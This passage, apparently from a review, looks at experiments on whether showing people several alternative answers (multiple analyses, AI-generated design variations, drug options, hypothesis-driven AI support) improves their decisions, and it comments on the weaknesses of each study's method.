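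The comparison favours showing several analyses because the single analysis was always the lowest or highest of the nine, and one from the middle would have misled people less. The experiment is therefore better evidence that one unrepresentative analysis can mislead people than that alternatives help in general. It also differs from the teacher's problem, because participants had no personal circumstances that made one analysis right for them.

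Reading several analyses took an extra 138 seconds on average, and people found the task harder. Seeing contradictory results barely widened the range of values they considered plausible. Some used the median, some looked for the one correct analysis, and one picked the analysis that best matched their existing beliefs, which is risky because a wide enough selection of analyses can support almost any opinion.

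Still, people rarely thought of alternatives for themselves. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific factor to add or statistical model to use. About two-thirds preferred the display with several analyses. The alternatives shown came from human experts, and a real agent would have to find reasonable ones itself.

### When answers differ in taste

Image generators often show a grid of designs, partly to encourage people to explore. In *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, Chen and Jiao (2026) tested whether people favour designs in the middle of such a grid's range of styles.

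They arranged posters on a scale from −3 (sparse) to +3 (busy), with 0 in the middle. Fifty people then chose their favourite from each of 16 sets of eight posters. Half of the sets covered the whole scale, and the other half contained only similar posters from near the middle. The researchers counted how often people chose either of two particular posters at 0, which random choice would do 25% of the time:

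| Set | Positions of the posters | Chose a counted middle poster |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | −3, −2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 56% |
| Similar | −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 34% |

Chen and Jiao conclude that more variety strengthens the pull towards the middle. The way they counted choices undermines this conclusion, because the sets of similar posters had four middle posters, all at 0, and they counted only two of them. If people chose the other two just as often, they picked a middle poster 68% of the time in those sets.

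The 56% for varied sets is well above chance, but people may simply like moderately busy posters. A better test would show the same poster in the middle of one set and at the edge of another. If people chose it more often in the middle, the set would be influencing their taste. The researchers also made the posters by hand to control their style, so the result may not carry over to the less predictable output of an image generator.

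The practical point survives either explanation. Generating more varied designs doesn't guarantee that people will choose more varied ones.

### Does having more options put people off choosing?

*Choice overload* is the idea that too many options can make people less willing to choose, worse at choosing, or less satisfied and less sure afterwards. *Too many cooks could spoil the broth* (Herwartz and Strumann, 2024) reviews studies that report each of these effects.

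In an influential 1995 experiment, Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir asked doctors about a patient with hip pain who was due to see a surgeon. When the doctors could also try one new drug, 47% chose to try it. When they could try either of two drugs, only 28% chose one. The apparent lesson was that medical software should suggest few alternatives.

Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, found the opposite in a randomised trial with 402 US physicians. Each physician considered an updated version of the hip case and a second case, in which a patient with back pain asked for more of an opioid. They could keep the existing plan or choose an alternative:

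| Alternatives offered | Hip pain: chose one | Back pain: chose one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% | 30.5% |
| 2 | 67.8% | 55.2% |
| 3 | Not tested | 58.8% |
| 4 | Not tested | 55.2% |

Across both cases, physicians chose an alternative in 44% of decisions when they had one alternative and 62% when they had two or more. Having more than two made no clear difference to this share. Random choice would also raise the share as alternatives were added, but the rise would have continued beyond two, from 67% with two alternatives to 80% with four.

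The researchers, not an AI model, drew these options at random from a list of anti-inflammatory drugs with similar benefits and risks, so that none was clearly better. The trial therefore measured physicians' willingness to leave the existing plan, not their ability to find the best treatment. Seeing a second drug may also have led physicians to think that this type of treatment was the recommended one.

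One reason for caution is that 58% of the physicians offered one alternative were women, compared with 41% of the others, a gap that random assignment would rarely produce. The trial also doesn't overturn everything in the 1995 paper, because it didn't repeat the cases of surgeons considering an operation on a neck artery or legislators considering hospital closures. The original abstract, which a co-author of the trial quotes in *More options, more action* (Collins, 2025), reported similar effects in those cases.

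Longer lists can still make it harder to find the best option. *Physician Trainees' Decision Making and Information Processing* asked medical students and junior doctors to find the cheapest of several drug insurance plans. They succeeded 48% of the time overall, and the odds of success were about ten times higher with three plans than with nine. Guessing alone would produce a fourfold difference, since a random pick has odds of 1 to 2 with three plans and 1 to 8 with nine. The larger difference suggests that the longer list also made people worse at the task.

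The two results are compatible, since a second alternative can make people more willing to act even though a list of nine makes the best one harder to find.

### Recommending an answer or helping people explore

An AI can also present the evidence for different possibilities without saying which it favours. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared this *hypothesis-driven* design with ordinary recommendations. The 290 people in the analysis judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. The AI's answers came from GPT-4, and the researchers selected them so that 70% were right.

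Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the designs, but the types of error did. To see how this can happen, suppose two people each judge 100 sets with the theme and 100 without it:

| | Themes missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict person | 31 | 7 | 81% | 0.5 |
| Lenient person | 7 | 31 | 81% | −0.5 |

They are equally accurate, but the lenient person needs less evidence to say yes. The threshold comes from the share of real themes that a person finds (the hit rate) and the share of absent themes that they wrongly report (the false alarm rate):

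threshold = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. Compared with people who had no AI, the experiment's participants changed their thresholds as follows:

| AI support | Change in threshold |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with alternatives to explore | −0.21 |
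| Exploration without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Recommendations made people more willing to say that the theme was present. In a police investigation, for example, this could lead to more false accusations even if overall accuracy stayed the same.

However, a lower threshold could be an improvement where missing something is the more serious mistake, because people without AI had a strict one. The evidence for exploration is also limited. Exploration took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for a plain recommendation, and didn't make people significantly more accurate. It had a smaller effect on the threshold, but may still have had some effect.

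### When alternatives are most likely to help

In these studies, several answers tend to help when the options differ in a way that matters, the person can judge them, there are few of them, and nothing points too strongly to the model's top-ranked option. There is some evidence against each of these four conditions.

Real differences between the answers matter most when the model is wrong. In the Nobel experiment, extra passages that repeated the wrong answer did almost nothing to protect people from being misled by it. Among people who knew the right answer, all three who read one wrong passage switched to the wrong answer, as did all seven who read two and eight of the nine who read three. A second, nearly equivalent drug did change many of the physicians' decisions, but they were choosing among reasonable treatments, so they didn't need the alternatives to reveal a mistake.

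People also have to recognise a better option when they see it. GPT-3, for example, usually wrote at least one acceptable explanation of a commonsense answer, but that helps only a reader who can pick it out. Benk and Miller found that people with more knowledge of the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but recommendations shifted their thresholds just as much as other people's.

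The case for showing few options is strongest when each option takes effort to assess, as insurance plans do. Showing people nine analyses reduced their reliance on extreme results slightly more than showing them three, although the difference was uncertain. One chart showed all nine results, so people could see the overall pattern without reading each analysis. Nine long written answers would be much harder to take in.

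Showing people which answer the model ranks highest can undo the benefit of alternatives. In the word experiment, people who could explore alternatives but also saw a recommendation shifted their thresholds about as much as those who saw only the recommendation. This fits the theory of shortlists, in which trusting the algorithm's order too much cancels the gain from choosing. But hiding the model's ranking removes useful information when the model is more accurate than the person. Unanimous advice from three AIs improved people's predictions about reoffending and dating, even though people also followed it when it was wrong.

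Asking people to answer before they see the model's suggestions doesn't reliably solve this problem. Lee and colleagues' participants answered first, but when the passages agreed with each other and not with them, 54 out of 57 still switched.
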